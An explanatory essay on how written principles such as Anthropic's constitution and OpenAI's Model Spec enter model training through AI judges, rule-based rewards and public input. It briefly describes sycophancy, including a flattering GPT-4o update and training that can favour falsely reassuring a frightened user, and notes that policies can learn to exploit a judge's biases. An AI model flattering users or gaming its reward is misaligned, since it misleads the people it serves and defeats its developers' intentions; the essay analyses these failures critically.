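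These figures are approximate. The readers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thick", meaning rooted in a social context, or "thin". Smart and colleagues also found the papers by searching for work that cited four well-known studies, all of which trained models on human comparisons, so the reliance on preferences is partly a result of how they chose the sample. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so they can't show what laboratories do now. Over that period, researchers increasingly replaced human raters with models because people were slow, expensive or unreliable, a change that Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans" and that has continued since.

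### How written principles enter training

A model that replaces a rater needs instructions, and these are where written principles come in. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, constitutional AI, in December 2022:

1. **Revision.** A model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. It then reads a principle from a short list, criticises its own answer in light of it and writes a better one. Developers fine-tune the model on the improved answers.
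2. **Comparison.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A judging model reads both, along with a principle, and gives the probability that each is the better one.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Developers train a reward model on these AI comparisons and train the policy against it as in ordinary RLHF. In the original version, the AI comparisons covered harmlessness, and people still voted on helpfulness.

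The final stage still trains on preference comparisons, but a model judges them instead of people. The judge should pick the answer that sends the woman to a doctor if its principle favors honesty, but may pick the reassuring answer if the principle favors comfort. It can also give a probability, such as 80%, where a human vote records only which answer won, but that probability is not the share of people who would agree. When Anthropic's judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities were so extreme that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

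Developers can also have a model grade one answer at a time against specific rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model check statements about each answer, such as whether a refusal was judgmental. They combined the results into a score and added it to the reward model's score. In the mole example, the statements might be that the answer recommends a doctor, acknowledges the user's fear, and doesn't claim the mole is harmless. A developer who finds the trained model too blunt can give the statement about fear more weight without collecting new votes.

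### What the laboratories say they do

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer constitution for its Claude models. It is the "final authority" on how the company wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the text to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

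OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI uses it in training, evaluation and governance. In OpenAI's tests, the rate at which its models complied with the spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, so these figures show that its models have moved closer to its intentions, but not whether those intentions are good.

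Neither company says a written text has replaced every other signal. In 2025 OpenAI described reinforcement learning that rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour, but OpenAI did not give the weights.

The weights matter most in cases like the mole. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.9 for following the written rules and 0.4 for pleasing users, while the reassuring answer scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the honest answer scores higher only when the weight on pleasing users is below about 58%. Above that, training favors the reassuring answer, even if the developer's written rules forbid false comfort. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

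Other developers are at an earlier stage. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training.

### Are AI judges as good as human raters?

The clearest comparison comes from Google. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained models in the same way on human votes and on comparisons made by a language model, then had people judge the results. People preferred both kinds of model to one with only supervised fine-tuning, by very similar margins:

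| Task and measure | Human votes | AI comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, preferred to fine-tuning alone | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to fine-tuning alone | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

Mu and colleagues found a similar advantage for safety. Their rule-based training scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, while training on human feedback scored 91.7.

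AI judges therefore seem able to match ordinary annotators on everyday requests, and to do better where a developer can spell out the rule. Their advantage on refusals is not surprising, because annotators find refusals hard to judge consistently. But Lee and colleagues used human approval as the final test, so we can't tell from their results whether an AI judge would be better at catching a confident but wrong statement about a mole.

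### What moves to the authors and the judge

Written principles remove some of the limits of voting. Anyone can read them and check whether they put honesty above comfort, whereas researchers have to infer such priorities from thousands of votes. The company can also change the priorities without hiring new annotators. Visitors who enjoy provoking a chatbot no longer decide what it should refuse, unless the developer also trains on their clicks.

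When a model is trained on a written constitution, its authors decide whose values count. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote Claude's constitution, with contributions from several Claude models. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe its purpose as instilling the values Anthropic wants Claude to follow. A handful of authors can at least give reasons for their choices, which a reward model trained on the votes of 40 contractors cannot. But they are far fewer than the people who live with the results.

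No text settles every case, so the judging model has to decide much of what remains. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to a judge balancing competing interests when statutes and precedents support more than one outcome. People can ask whose values the judge applied. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. They argue that plain text offers no reliable way to choose among these responses, and that each correction, such as "but be safe", can clash with other principles in ways nobody predicted.

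This criticism applies more to a one-line principle than to Anthropic's constitution, which explains the reasons behind its values and which Mor and colleagues put at 84 pages. A longer text gives the judge more guidance but also more passages to reconcile. Whatever the wording, a judging model can have the same kinds of bias and blind spot as a reward model, and a policy trained hard against it can learn to exploit them.

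Edelman and colleagues want developers to represent values in a more structured form, which they call thick models of value. These would restrict what counts as a value without dictating which values people hold. One restriction would exclude aims, such as getting rich, that are only means to something else. Another would accept a new value only if it corrects an error in an old one or explains when each of two conflicting values should give way. In the case of the woman with the mole, honesty and kindness might both follow from a broader value of helping her face her situation. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

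### Asking the public for principles

Letting the public write the constitution takes some power back from its usual authors. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on a constitution written by Anthropic. The two texts overlapped by roughly half. The publicly guided model showed less social bias in tests and roughly matched the other in mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model served the public better, since the researchers still chose which statements to merge and how to word them for training.

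The process also produced statements such as "The AI should be fun", which Edelman and colleagues consider impossible to apply consistently. They also worry about slogans, because "Family Values" may express a considered view about children's welfare or just political loyalty.

Moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues that Edelman and colleagues describe in detail, is designed to elicit people's values rather than slogans. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some participants first wanted the model to tell her not to do it because of the Bible. After reflection, they focused on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by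 moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combine these judgments into a graph that shows which values people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is a high share for a question about abortion. However, the method stops before anyone trains a model on the winning values, so the figure measures how people felt about the procedure rather than how an assistant would behave. A language model also conducts the interviews, and it could nudge people towards values it can easily express.

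OpenAI says it is investing in ways for the public to comment on the Model Spec, which it calls "collective alignment", but it keeps control of the document. Even if most people accepted a rule that an assistant should never hide a dangerous symptom, the judging model would still have to decide how blunt an answer to a frightened woman should be.
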